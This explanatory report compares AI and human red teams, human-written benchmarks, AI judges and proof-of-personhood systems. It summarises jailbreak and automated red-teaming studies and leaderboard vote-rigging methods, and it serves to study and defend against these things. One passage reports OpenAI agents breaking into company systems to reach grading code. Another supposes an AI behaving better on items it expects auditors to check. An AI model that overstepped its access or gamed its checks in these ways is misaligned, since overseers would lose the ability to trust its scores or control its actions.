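In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) had ten security professionals and several AI agents look for flaws in the same university network of about 8,000 machines. They asked each professional to work for at least ten hours. They also ran two versions of their own system, ARTEMIS, and counted what each version found in its first ten hours.

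| | Reports submitted | Valid reports | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten professionals | 71 | 69 | about $60 each |
| ARTEMIS, several companies' models | 11 | 9 | $59 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 only | 11 | 6 | $18 |

On a score that rewarded severe and technically difficult flaws, the better version of ARTEMIS beat nine of the ten professionals. But together the professionals found 49 different flaws, most of which only one or two of them reported, so each extra person kept finding new ones. ARTEMIS found 9 flaws in ten hours, while the professionals worked about 100 hours in total, so these counts don't mean that people were five times as good.

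The professionals and ARTEMIS also missed different flaws. Eight of the ten professionals found a critical flaw that gave them control of Windows machines through a graphical interface. ARTEMIS struggled with the interface and reported only minor problems on the same machines. Both versions of ARTEMIS found a flaw in an old server that modern browsers would not load, and every professional missed it.

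Lin and colleagues then gave ARTEMIS hints about four flaws that it had missed but people had found. It found each one at least once, so its main difficulty was identifying what to look for. They expect agents to close much of the gap as they get better at using graphical interfaces. Models have improved a lot since 2025.

The agents' hourly costs don't include the time of the researchers who watched every session, ready to stop it. The professionals used ordinary scanning programs and may also have used AI assistants, which their instructions didn't mention.

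### Attacks on language models

*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts to defeat language models in 30 challenges on Crucible, a public site. Users who automated at least some of their attempts at a challenge solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for users who worked by hand. On some challenges that called for creative reasoning, successful manual users were about five times faster.

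This is weak evidence that AI attackers beat people. "Automated" here means that a person ran a script, and more than half of the automated cases also included manual work. Only about 5% of users automated anything, and they were probably more skilled than the rest. Mulla and colleagues, who work for the company that runs Crucible, also classed any session with more than 1,000 requests as automated, so a user could end up in the more successful group just by being persistent.

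*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) compared people with an automated search on 29 scenarios that tested models' defences, and the people did better. In each scenario, at least one person succeeded. But the comparison counts all the participants as one team, and they put more effort into some scenarios than others. It therefore shows what a group can achieve, and a typical participant may have done worse than the automated search.

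The most useful result for dividing the work between people and machines comes from *AutoRedTeamer* (2025), an automated attacker that can use methods devised by people, methods it devised itself, or both. It succeeded 75% of the time with only the human methods, 78% with only its own, and 82% or 86% with the two combined (the paper gives both figures). *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) reports a similar pattern in earlier work, where people often miss strange-looking inputs that automated searches find, and automated systems don't produce some of the methods that people discovered.

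### When AI helps the red team

In a classroom study by Park and colleagues, 71 students looked for failures in a shopping assistant for 12 minutes without AI help and 12 minutes with it, in varying order. The AI suggested tests, flagged possible failures and drafted reports. The students' average success rate was 4.0% without AI and 14.2% with it.

However, the students decided what counted as a success, and when they had AI help, they saw the AI's verdict first. Their failure category matched the AI's in 96% of the cases it flagged, and they submitted 150 of 160 AI-drafted reports unedited. They didn't accept every flag, though. The AI flagged 275 of 310 tests, and the students recorded only 51 successes. But nobody rechecked the conversations without knowing which ones had involved AI, so some of the improvement may come from more generous marking.

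AI help raised the average number of kinds of attack each student tried from 2.5 to 3.3. But the students working without AI had, as a group, already covered every kind, so AI added no new ones. Some students also began to imitate the AI's suggestions. A company that wants a second, different search should therefore keep its human team from seeing the automated team's output until both have finished.

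### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

The largest public test of automated teams is the final of the AI Cyber Challenge, which banned human help. The seven finalists' systems ran for about 143 hours and fixed 43 of the 54 planted flaws they found. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports this as 68% of the flaws found, and Ghanem repeats the figure, but 43 is 80% of the 54 flaws found and 68% of all 63 planted. Carney's award slides, in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, also calculate percentages from all the planted flaws, but they use a total of 70, which DARPA later corrected.

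DARPA first reported 18 real flaws, with 11 fixes. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a later analysis of the competition data, counts 25, with 12 fixed.

Zhang and colleagues also ran a fuzzer without a language model, which could catch 34 of the 63 planted flaws. Six of the seven systems each found between 7 and 16 flaws that the fuzzer couldn't. Neither the fuzzer nor the systems found some flaws hidden behind several steps of encryption, or some that caused failures so similar that the systems treated them as one. Other misses were due to ordinary engineering failures. One project needed about a terabyte of disk space, which probably disabled two of the systems.

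No human team searched the same code, so the competition shows only what people add after the search, not what they would have added to it. Zhang and colleagues had two simpler AI agents write fixes, and experts reviewed by hand the fixes that passed every automatic check. The experts rejected 20 of 53 from one agent and 26 of 57 from the other. One fix stopped a crash but gave the edges of images the wrong colours. Even the two top-scoring finalists got 16% and 21% of their fixes wrong.

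### Estimating what both teams missed

Nobody knows how many real flaws remain in the 54 million lines of code that these systems searched. Two separate teams can estimate such a number by *capture-recapture*, which biologists use to count animals. The biologists catch some animals, tag and release them, and later catch a second sample (*Inferring the size of the causal universe*, 2018). If a third of the second sample has tags, they had probably tagged about a third of the population.

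Suppose an automated team finds 60 flaws, a human team finds 30, and 20 are on both lists. The automated team found 20 of the human team's 30 flaws, or two thirds. If it found two thirds of all the flaws, the total is

60 × 30 / 20 = 90

The teams have found 70 different flaws (60 + 30 − 20) out of an estimated 90 (60 × 30 ÷ 20), so about 20 remain unfound. The human team found half as many flaws as the automated team and only ten new ones, but without it the company would not know whether the automated team's 60 were nearly all of them.

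Small samples make the estimate uncertain. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) uses a version of the formula by the statistician Douglas Chapman that works better for them:

(60 + 1) × (30 + 1) / (20 + 1) − 1 ≈ 89

The usual 95% range around this estimate is about 72 to 106 flaws, which would leave 2 to 36 unseen. If the human team had found only 9 flaws, 6 of them shared, the range for unseen flaws would be zero to about 54. A token human exercise therefore provides little information about how many flaws remain.

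The calculation assumes that the teams' successes are independent. Let a(x) be the probability that the automated team finds flaw x, and h(x) the probability that the human team does. If N is the true number of flaws, the estimate tends towards

N × E[a]E[h] / (E[a]E[h] + Cov(a,h))

This is the same covariance as in the escape-rate formula. When the same flaws are hard for both teams, it is positive and the estimate is too low. For example, suppose the system contains another 60 flaws that neither team can find. The teams would still report 60, 30 and 20, and the estimate would still be 90, but the true total would be 150 and 80 flaws would remain unseen.

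Using a second automated team makes this worse. If it also finds 60 flaws, 54 of which the first team also found, the formula gives a total of about 67. Together the teams have found 66, so the search looks almost complete. Two copies of one model would produce the most reassuring estimate, because they would find nearly the same flaws. A company should treat an estimate from two similar teams as a minimum.

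The estimate can also be too high, because the overlap is small if each team specialises in flaws that the other can't find. Matching the lists is also hard, because two reports may describe one flaw in different words. Judging by the published titles and scores, people found about three of the nine flaws that the better version of ARTEMIS found in the university network. From these figures, Chapman's formula gives an estimated total of about 124 flaws. If people had reported two more of the nine under other names, the estimate would be about 82.

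Software engineers have estimated remaining defects this way since 1992, treating each inspector's list as a sample. Researchers later checked the method by planting 15 to 29 known defects in each of several documents. Companies could test it on a human red team and an automated one by planting flaws and seeing how close the estimate comes.

### What human red teams cost

Park and colleagues note that most organisations lack the experts and time for rigorous red teaming. Human testing is also slow. Lin and colleagues estimate that a professional network test typically takes one to two weeks, while a company may change its software every day. An automated team can repeat its own tests after every change. It can also repeat the human team's tests that found failures, so people have to discover each failure only once. The practitioners Park and colleagues interviewed wanted this kind of replay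 to check whether a fix had worked.

Some red-teaming can also harm the people who do it. Red-teamers may have to read disturbing answers and invent disturbing requests, and *PersonaTeaming* lists protecting them as one reason for the interest in automation. Machines can generate most of this material, but people still have to judge a sample of it. Companies should limit these people's exposure and use them only where their judgment could change the result.

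### How much to keep human-only

No published comparison varies the human share of a red team and measures the result, so there is no evidence for any particular percentage. Automated teams can run nearly all the tests, since they are good at volume and repetition. The case for a separate human team rests on the different failures it finds, and that case is stronger in some domains than in others:

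- *Software flaws that a program can confirm*, such as crashes: automated teams can do most of the searching. People are more useful for reviewing the fixes.
- *Live networks and finished products*: a separate human exercise before major releases is worth its cost, because people and agents have found different serious flaws. The case will weaken if newer agents close the gap.
- *Defences against deliberate misuse of a model*: a human exercise is worthwhile here too, preferably with many participants, since the best evidence for people comes from a crowd.
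- *Harms that depend on culture, profession or personal circumstances*: people should do the largest share here, both in choosing what to test and in judging the answers. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that failures often differ between communities, so a few experts from similar backgrounds are not enough. This recommendation rests more on argument than on head-to-head results.
- *Extremely disturbing material*: automated teams should do as much as possible, with a few trained and supported specialists checking samples of both the failures and the passes.

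In the domains that keep a human team, its members can use scanners and other fixed-rule tools, but not language models. They need enough time to find a few dozen flaws, because otherwise too few will match the automated team's findings to estimate how many flaws both teams missed.

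## Tests written, answered and graded by people

A red team looks for failures that nobody has listed yet. Most other evaluations compare a model's answers with something that people have supplied, and "human benchmark" can refer to any of three such things:

- An *answer key* is the list of answers that count as correct. In the strictest version, people write the questions and answers without AI and keep them private.
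- A *human baseline* is the score that people reach on the same questions.
- A *preference vote* is one person's choice between two models' answers. Public leaderboards combine many votes into a ranking.

AI can get into the writing, answering and grading of a test. A model may have written the answer key, the people who set the human baseline may have asked a chatbot, and a script may have cast the votes.

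### Answer keys written partly by models

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) describes the test that Hossain and colleagues later gave to GPT, Claude and Grok. For 475 of its 1,865 prompts, an AI judge has to pick out the factually accurate answer. Two language models labelled these answers separately, and Malik and colleagues used a label only if both models agreed on it. They then spot-checked some examples. Other parts of the test had stricter checks. For example, people verified every item on maths and safety.

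Requiring two models to agree removes most errors only if the models make mistakes on different answers. If each is wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, about 1.2% of the labels they agree on are wrong. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, close to what Hossain and colleagues measured among newer judges, 6% are wrong. A judge tested against these labels is then marked correct when it makes the same mistake as the labelling models.

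Some answer keys rely even more on models. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), human experts scored 15 of 54 code samples, and a model calibrated on their scores labelled the other 39. The paper acknowledges that its figures for how well AI judges match the key therefore mostly measure their agreement with another model.

People also write faulty answer keys. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very difficult questions. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) closely reviewed 99 of its physics questions and found 16 whose reference answer was incorrect or physically impossible. A model that answered all 99 correctly would score only about 84%. Test builders can make this problem worse by keeping only the questions that models fail, because a question with a wrong key looks the same as one that is too hard for the models. One remedy is to have a second expert answer each question before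 seeing the key.

### How many human labels an AI judge can save

Using an AI judge for grading saves the expert time needed to write and check an answer key, but Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that it can reverse a ranking of models. Suppose a judge gets 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions right, and its answers serve as the key. Model A gets the same 80 right plus 5 more, for a true score of 85%, while model B gets them right plus 15 more, for a true score of 95%. Graded against the key, A scores 95% and B scores 85%, because each model is marked wrong on the extra questions it got right.

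Statisticians can correct for a judge's bias. They let the judge grade a large number of answers, have experts grade a small random sample as well, and adjust for the average difference:

estimated score = average AI grade + average of (true grade − AI grade) in the sample

This works however biased the judge is, but a poor judge saves few expert labels. To see how few, let m be the share of the tested model's answers that are correct, g the share of answers that the judge grades correctly, and ρ the correlation between the judge's grades and the true grades. Dorner and colleagues prove that no unbiased method can make n randomly chosen expert labels worth more than n / (1 − ρ²) labels. They also prove that

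if 0.5 ≤ g ≤ m, then ρ² ≤ 0.5

If the AI judge is no better at grading than the tested model is at answering, adding AI grades, however many, can at most halve the number of expert labels an organisation needs.

This is because a judge can be accurate and still provide little information. Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 answers right. Each of the three judges in this table grades 900 of the 1,000 answers correctly.

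| Wrong answers the judge catches (of 100) | Right answers it marks wrong (of 900) | Expert labels saved, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 50 | 50 | 20% |
| 100 | 100 | 44% |

The first judge simply passes everything. Its 90% accuracy comes entirely from the quality of the model it is grading.

When Dorner and colleagues tested real judges on two benchmarks, the saving stayed below half except when strong models graded a much weaker one. But the limit doesn't apply to tasks where grading is much easier than answering. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the tested model, the limit for the standard method rises from twofold to fourfold. More careful sampling can also help somewhat.

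The theorem requires the expert labels to be correct, but they don't have to come from people. A fixed-rule program could supply them for some tasks. The theorem also applies to human graders, so a crowd of non-experts who are less accurate than the model they grade saves no more expert labels than an equally accurate AI judge.

The trusted labels also need to be free of the AI judges' own biases. Hossain and colleagues correct for errors that AI judges share, using methods that require about 100 trusted labels. They warn that systematic errors in those labels could distort the result. Labels from another model would probably contain such errors.

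An organisation can avoid the problem by having experts grade every answer. *EuroExec* (2026), a test of executive decisions, did this, but a different group of experts would give somewhat different scores. Once the original experts are no longer available, nobody can add a new model without repeating the whole study. Keeping the old answers would help, because new experts could regrade some of them to show whether the new group is stricter than the first.

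### Baselines and the people who set them

A human score of 80% means little unless readers know who the people were, how hard they tried and what tools they used. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 115 human baselines against a checklist. They concluded that the methods were not rigorous or well documented enough to measure differences between people and models reliably, which undermines many claims that a model is "superhuman".

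Researchers face a similar problem when they study how much AI helps people by comparing a group that uses AI with a control group that works without it. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 experts who had run these studies. Because AI is now part of everyday work, it is hard to decide what the control group may use and to keep its members from using AI.

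Suppose AI raises the success rate on a task from 40% to 60%, but a quarter of the control group secretly uses it. The control group will succeed 45% of the time, and AI will appear to raise the success rate by 15 percentage points instead of 20. If the task is a step towards building a biological weapon, the study will understate the danger. This matters because seven of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with the experts looked at worst-case misuse.

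Some people may refuse to work without AI. In August 2025, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI, began an experiment with 57 experienced software developers (METR, 2026). The developers submitted tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. More developers than before declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One developer finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI.

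METR estimated that AI saved returning developers 18% of their time and new ones 4%, but considers these figures unreliable. They are probably too low, because the developers and tasks missing from the study are the ones AI would have helped most. Lower pay also kept some developers away, since METR paid $50 an hour, down from $150 in an earlier study.

In any baseline that relies on volunteers, people who still agree to work unaided may differ from those who don't, and nobody knows whether they are better or worse at the task. METR's ideas for new studies include shorter and more intense experiments, higher pay and fixed tasks. These would suit human-only checks well, because the organisation running the check usually chooses the tasks anyway.

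### Votes on public leaderboards

On LMArena, formerly called Chatbot Arena, a user types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The site combines the votes with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model a score so that

probability that A beats B = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ)

where a and b are the two models' scores. The site chooses the scores that best fit all the votes. Each score therefore depends on the others, and a vote between two models can change the rank of a third.

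Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, used more than 100,000 past votes on 55 models to test three ways of exploiting this:

- *Strategic voting*: supporters of a model vote for it whenever it appears and otherwise vote for the worse of the two models, which pulls down its rivals. When the attacker cast up to 10,000 votes and calculated the most useful choice each time, some models rose by as many as 20 places.
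- *Strategic nomination*: the attacker enters copies of a model that loses to the favoured model but usually beats its rivals. Ten copies moved one model from 19th place to 4th.
- *Strategic prompting*: the attacker writes every prompt in a language or subject where the favoured model is strongest, and then votes honestly.

Combining the methods raised one model by 45 places. Hiding the models' names offers limited protection, because Fleisig and colleagues could identify open-weight models from their answers with more than 80% precision.

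Smaller attacks can also work. In simulations, *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) found that about a thousand votes could change the rankings if the site had no defences. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) found that hundreds were enough. The first paper's team worked with the site's developers on defences such as logins and bot-blocking tests, which it expects to make attacks much more expensive.

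Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, found that reversing three of 57,477 votes was enough to change the top-ranked model. The practical risk is smaller than this suggests, because an outsider can't reverse other people's votes and random changes hardly affected the ranking. Still, a lead that depends on three votes is effectively a tie and deserves little weight, even if every vote is honest. Producing a statistically clear new order took 13 times as many changes on average.

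Companies can also gain an advantage without casting any votes. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Meta privately tested 27 model variants on LMArena before it released Llama 4, and a few companies could publish only their best results. If 27 equally good variants each get a score with a standard error of 5 points, the best score will be about 10 points too high on average, purely by luck. LMArena disputes some of the paper's criticisms.

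The voting attacks are all simulations, so they show what is possible but not how often it happens. Proving that each voter is a different person would stop one person from casting a thousand votes, but it wouldn't stop strategic prompting by a company's real employees or the entry of extra models. An organisation that needs a trustworthy ranking should choose the voters, prompts and models itself.

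### Humanity's First Exam

As models improve, people find it harder to write questions that models can't answer. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) collects questions that are easy for people. The researchers, all at Google, kept only those that at least one of several leading models had got wrong. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. The test has 544 questions in 136 families, each with an original question and three close variants.

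They gave the test to 18 models, with six attempts at each question. The top five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. But when a model had to answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each, the same five succeeded on only 86% of families on average. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded on 92.4%.

Kelly and colleagues had four people answer each original question with only pen and paper or a plain notepad, and banned AI, web search and calculators. People were right 80.3% of the time on the 315 candidate questions and 90.8% of the time on the 136 in the final test. New people would probably score somewhat lower on the final test, because the researchers kept only questions that at least three of the same four people had solved.

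So the top models are already more accurate on a single try than one unaided person. The 86% also isn't evidence that people are more consistent, because no person answered the variants or repeated a question. Someone with a 9.2% chance of getting each answer wrong would get 16 in a row right only about 21% of the time. The answer key is more reliable than any one person because several people checked each original question, which usually took them a minute or two.

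The test can still reveal errors that models share. In one family of four questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, although they had little trouble with the other three. About 73% of wrong answers came from misreading an image. People and models also tended to find different kinds of question hard. People did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always solved, while models struggled with counting objects and reading text in images. This contrast suggests that people are a useful check on AI judges that grade images, although some of it may come from choosing questions that models fail.

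It can also measure reliability when models' single-try scores are too close to distinguish them. But an organisation that repeats questions and looks only for inconsistent answers could miss most of a model's errors. GPT-6.2 Astra got at least one of four tries right on 97.9% of questions and all four right on 97.5%, so when it got a question wrong, it usually did so on all four tries.

The test can't measure how often models fail in ordinary use, because its questions come from their weak spots. It also can't measure abilities beyond those of the people who wrote it. Gemini 3.1 Pro marks the answers, so the grading still involves AI. Claude Fable 5.2 reviewed the answers marked wrong and found that only about 3% might have been right, but that review couldn't find wrong answers that Gemini had accepted.

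### Keeping the key away from the models

Kelly and colleagues published 112 of the questions and kept the other 432 private so that developers can't train models on the private ones, deliberately or by accident. If a model does much better on the public questions than on the private ones, its training data may have included the public ones.

Storing a test's answer key privately on a company network may not be enough to protect it, and a model that can reach the key can get a perfect score without being able to do the task. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the company's own systems and reached grading code. According to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked by Its Own Rogue AI* (2026), OpenAI said the activity targeted the automated systems that evaluate its models but didn't ultimately affect the records those systems reviewed.

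The most important answer keys should therefore be kept on paper or on a computer with no network connection. A person can carry the model's answers to the key and grade them there. The questions are harder to protect, because anyone who tests a model through a developer's website sends the questions to that developer. Test owners can save some questions for later tests and retire those they have used. It also matters who owns the key. Google holds the private questions for a test that its own models take, although an OpenAI model currently has the top score.

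### How small a human audit can be

A clean spot audit puts an upper limit on an AI judge's error rate. Suppose a judge has graded 100,000 answers. An expert draws 150 at random, grades them without seeing the AI's grades, and then finds that the AI got all 150 right. If the AI's true error rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)¹⁵⁰. Setting that chance to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/150) ≈ 2.0%

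The expert can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 2%. This limit can be estimated by dividing 3 by the number of items checked. Finding one error in 150 raises the limit to 3.1%, and finding two raises it to 4.1%. The number of answers in the full set hardly matters, so the same audit would work for ten million. The audit would take less than four hours at a minute and a half per answer, the typical time for the candidate questions in Humanity's First Exam.

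Comparing two good models takes far more work. If one is right 97% of the time and the other 96%, an organisation would need about 5,300 separate questions for each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. An AI judge that halves the number of expert labels would be most valuable for such comparisons.

Several things can break the 2% limit:

- *The sample isn't random*, for example because it contains only cases on which AI judges disagree.
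- *The expert misses errors.* If the expert overlooks 40% of them, a clean audit only shows that the error rate is below about 3.3%. If the expert can't see a certain kind of error at all, the audit sets no limit on it.
- *Someone repeats the audit until it comes out clean.* With a true error rate of 2%, a single audit of 150 items has a 5% chance of finding nothing. At least one of ten audits will come out clean 39% of the time.
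- *The items are too similar.* If the 150 items are variants of 40 questions, they provide less information than 150 unrelated ones.
- *The AI can tell which items people will check.* It could then behave better on those, so the expert should draw the sample after the AI has finished.
- *The system changes.* The limit applies to the answers the expert sampled from, and a new model or a new kind of question requires a new audit.

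An average can also hide a serious problem in a small group. If 1% of the answers are in one language and the AI gets all of them wrong, a random sample of 150 will contain none of them 22% of the time. Drawing a separate sample from each group that matters fixes this.

Finally, a 2% error rate may be far too high. An AI that makes a million decisions could pass this audit and still get almost 20,000 of them wrong. To show that the error rate is below 0.1%, the expert would have to check 2,995 items without finding an error.

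## Proving that a real and distinct person is there

An organisation that hires ten experts for an audit can meet them and check their passports. Someone running a public leaderboard or an online panel of 500 strangers sees only accounts, and one person or program may control many of them. Opening many accounts to pass as many different people is called a *Sybil attack*. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) reports that when the US communications regulator asked for comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality rules in 2017, bots generated nearly 18 million of them.

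The computer scientist John Douceur introduced the term. *Identity Amortization* (2026) recounts how he showed that, without a central authority to vouch for identities, a network can't in general stop one party from presenting several identities. Roughly, whatever one account can send over the network, a second account on the same computer can send too. A defence therefore needs something scarce from outside the network, such as a body, an official document or a relationship.

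### Why CAPTCHAs no longer help

Websites long relied on CAPTCHAs, puzzles such as distorted letters that people were supposed to solve more easily than programs could. *Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026) reports that by 2010 people could already be hired to solve them for as little as a dollar per thousand. Programs can now solve them too, and one gets through every challenge in Google's reCAPTCHAv2 with no more attempts than a person needs. A 2026 test of seven solving services and six AI agents found such defences broadly ineffective. Agents still fail some newer tests that require realistic interaction with a page, but Porcelli cites a solver that adapts to each new defence within months.

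Making CAPTCHAs harder would keep out people as well as bots. *Personhood Credentials* (Ide and Sharma, 2025) cites a study in which only 48.5% of people solved a CAPTCHA on the first try. Even a CAPTCHA that no bot could solve would show that a person was present, but not that each account belonged to a different person, because one person can solve a hundred CAPTCHAs for a hundred accounts.

### Four ways to tell people apart

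*Proof of personhood* is any method of showing that an account belongs to one real, distinct person. The methods rely on different things being scarce.

In-person gatherings rely on the fact that nobody can be in two places at once. Organisers hold events in many towns at the same time, close the doors, and give everyone inside one anonymous token. Attendees need no documents or scans. But people who work or are ill at that hour miss out, and people in each town have to trust that organisers elsewhere didn't hand out extra tokens.

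In vouching networks, members confirm that they know one another. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) describes the usual defence against fake accounts. Software starts from a few trusted members and follows short random paths of vouching links. It assumes that honest members have many links to one another and few to fake accounts, so the paths rarely reach the fakes. Attacks at the edge of the network, where honest members also have few links, defeat this method. Siddarth, Ivliev and colleagues (2020), in *Who Watches the Watchmen?*, still see a role for people's subjective judgments of one another, because a system built only on certificates from trusted third parties doesn't settle who verifies those third parties.

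Government identity relies on an existing register that aims to list each person once. Porcelli notes that the designers of one well-known vouching system conceded that an authority with such a register would easily control Sybil attacks. But they objected that no single authority is trusted worldwide, and that demands for sensitive information scare users away.

Biometric systems compare a newcomer's body with those of everyone who enrolled earlier. They work across borders and without identity documents, but the comparison has to be extremely accurate. If a system with 18 million members wrongly matched two strangers once in a million comparisons, each newcomer would match about 18 existing members. To turn away fewer than 1% of newcomers by mistake, it would have to make fewer than about one false match in 1.8 billion comparisons. This is one reason to scan irises rather than faces.

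### How a personhood credential works

Adler and colleagues gave these methods a common form, the personhood credential, which builds on research into anonymous credentials that began in the 1980s. It certifies that an issuer believes the holder is a real person who has not already received a credential from that issuer. They require that an issuer give each person at most one credential, and that nobody be able to trace the holder's activity across websites, even if the websites and the issuer pool their records.

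They leave the cryptography open, and Choudhuri, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *A Cryptographic Framework for Proof of Personhood*, have begun to formalise it. One common design works like this:

1. *Enrolment.* The person's phone picks a long random secret, s. It calculates H(s), where H is a one-way function: easy to compute and practically impossible to reverse. The issuer checks that the applicant is a real person it hasn't enrolled before, then adds H(s) to a list. It never sees s.
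2. *Storage.* The phone keeps s.
3. *Proof of membership.* When a website asks for proof, the phone sends a *zero-knowledge proof*, which convinces the site that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Here the statement is "I know a secret whose H(s) is on the issuer's list". The site doesn't learn which entry it is.
4. *A code for this site.* The phone also sends the code H(s, site name), and the same proof shows that the code comes from the same secret.

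If the person tries to open a second account, the phone produces the same code and the site can refuse the account. The code depends on the site's name, so a different site receives an unrelated code, and the two sites can't tell that they share a visitor. A panel can use its own title in place of the site name, so each person can join every panel once without anyone linking their votes across panels.

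The secret has to be random. If the phone used a tax number instead, anyone with a list of tax numbers could calculate the code for each and see who had visited. An issuer that chose the secrets and kept copies could do the same.

Each step gives somebody an opportunity to cheat:

| Step | Who can cheat | How |
|---|---|---|
| Enrolment | The issuer | Adds entries for people who don't exist |
| Enrolment | The applicant | Enrols twice, or enrols with a secret that belongs to a buyer |
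| Storage | The holder or a thief | Sells, lends or steals the secret or the phone |
| Proof of membership | The site | Asks for a photo of a passport on the pretext of renewing the credential |
| Code for the site | The site | Links visits by network address, or invents participants of its own |

Invented people are especially hard to find because the proofs hide which entry a visitor holds. An outsider can't notice that a thousand entries always vote together, so someone has to audit the enrolment itself.

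A person who loses their phone gets a replacement credential with a new secret, and therefore a new code on every site. Someone could exploit this by voting, reporting their phone lost, and voting again. Adler and colleagues warn that easy replacement weakens the limit of one credential per person. A panel could reduce the risk by accepting only credentials issued before it announced the vote.

They also favour several issuers, so that people have a choice and no single institution controls access. But a site that accepts five issuers may admit the same person five times, so a panel of 500 could consist of only 100 people. That is tolerable on a forum, where the aim is to stop one person from running thousands of accounts. A panel that needs strict uniqueness should accept only one issuer.

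In 2024 Adler and colleagues based their case on AI's inability to pass as a person offline or break strong cryptography. The cryptographic assumption holds only while the algorithms in use remain secure, so issuers need to be able to replace them.

### World ID

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, co-founded World, a project that uses biometrics to prove that someone is a person. Its Orb, a device about the size of a football, photographs a person's face and irises before the project issues a World ID. Porcelli cites World's own count of about 18 million people verified.

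"Verified by World ID" can mean less than an Orb scan. World ID has three levels of proof (a selfie, a government document and the Orb), and each company decides which it requires, according to Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026). World released its identity app in more than 150 countries in October 2026, but EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* (2026) notes that "Proof of Human" still requires a visit to an Orb. A panel that wants unique people should ask which level its participants passed.

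The same month, World launched products for banks and other financial firms and made its check for Zoom calls generally available to companies. Torpey (2026) reports in *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes* that the Zoom check compares the Orb's photograph, a live selfie and frames from the video call, and that a badge appears beside the participant if all three match. After one check, the badge stays on the account for 24 hours by default, and an employer can extend that to 30 days. The badge is therefore evidence only of who was there at the time of the check, and somebody else could be using the account later that day.

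No bank was named as a customer at the launch. Bain Capital and VanEck Funds are among the first firms to adopt the Zoom check. But Bain's cryptocurrency arm and Pantera Capital, another early partner, had bought World's digital token, so Bain's and Pantera's interest in the product is weak evidence that buyers without a stake in World find it useful.

*World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* (Singal, 2026) reports that the banking launch also included verification for AI agents. Adler and colleagues had proposed a similar scheme, in which an agent shows that a real person is behind it and a site that suffers abuse can suspend that person's credential. This is useful for a marketplace, but a human-only panel needs to refuse agents that carry a person's proof, and it can do so only if the proof shows that the person has delegated to an agent.

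Regulators have objected to World's scans in several countries. Torpey lists the main cases:

- Hong Kong's privacy commissioner ordered the project to stop scanning in May 2024 and called its collection of face and iris images "unnecessary and excessive".
- Kenya's High Court ordered it in May 2025 to delete biometric data from the country, because it had induced people to consent by giving them tokens.
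- The Philippines' privacy commission ordered it to stop in October 2025, for similar reasons.

Authorities in Spain, Portugal and Indonesia have also acted against it.

### The EU wallet and the Clear Human Web

European Union law requires every member state to offer residents a free digital identity wallet by December 2026. The wallet holds a set of identifying data that must be unique within the member state. That rule alone wouldn't stop someone with ties to two countries from holding two sets.

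The wallet can't yet enforce one account per person. It must create a separate pseudonym for each service on request, but Porcelli points out that users can delete a pseudonym and get another. The technical framework keeps a limit on pseudonyms as a long-term requirement, but the design didn't support one as of October 2026. Zero-knowledge proofs for the wallet take less than a second on a phone, but the EU's reference app hadn't enabled them.

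Porcelli, an independent researcher, proposes a "Clear Human Web" built on this wallet. A person shows the wallet to one registered issuer, which signs a batch of tokens without seeing them, like signing the contents of a sealed envelope through carbon paper. The browser later uses up one token at each site that asks for one. The site learns that a person vouched for the visit, and the issuer can't recognise the token even if the site shares it.

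A site can't recognise a returning visitor from these tokens, so they suit reading better than voting. If an issuer gives each pseudonym k tokens, one pseudonym can open up to k sessions on a site, and a person who can make new pseudonyms can open more. Porcelli accepts that votes need the per-site code, which the proposal includes only in a later version that today's wallets can't support.

### A valid proof and somebody else's judgment

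All these systems show that a person exists and once enrolled, but not that this person wrote the judgment that arrives with the proof. Porcelli's design explicitly allows people to let a program act for them, and the site can't distinguish the program from the person. Adler and colleagues give the example of someone who hands a verified dating account to an AI agent. They argue that the harm stays small because the agent has only one account. That limit doesn't protect a human-only check, because an agent needs only one account to cast a vote.

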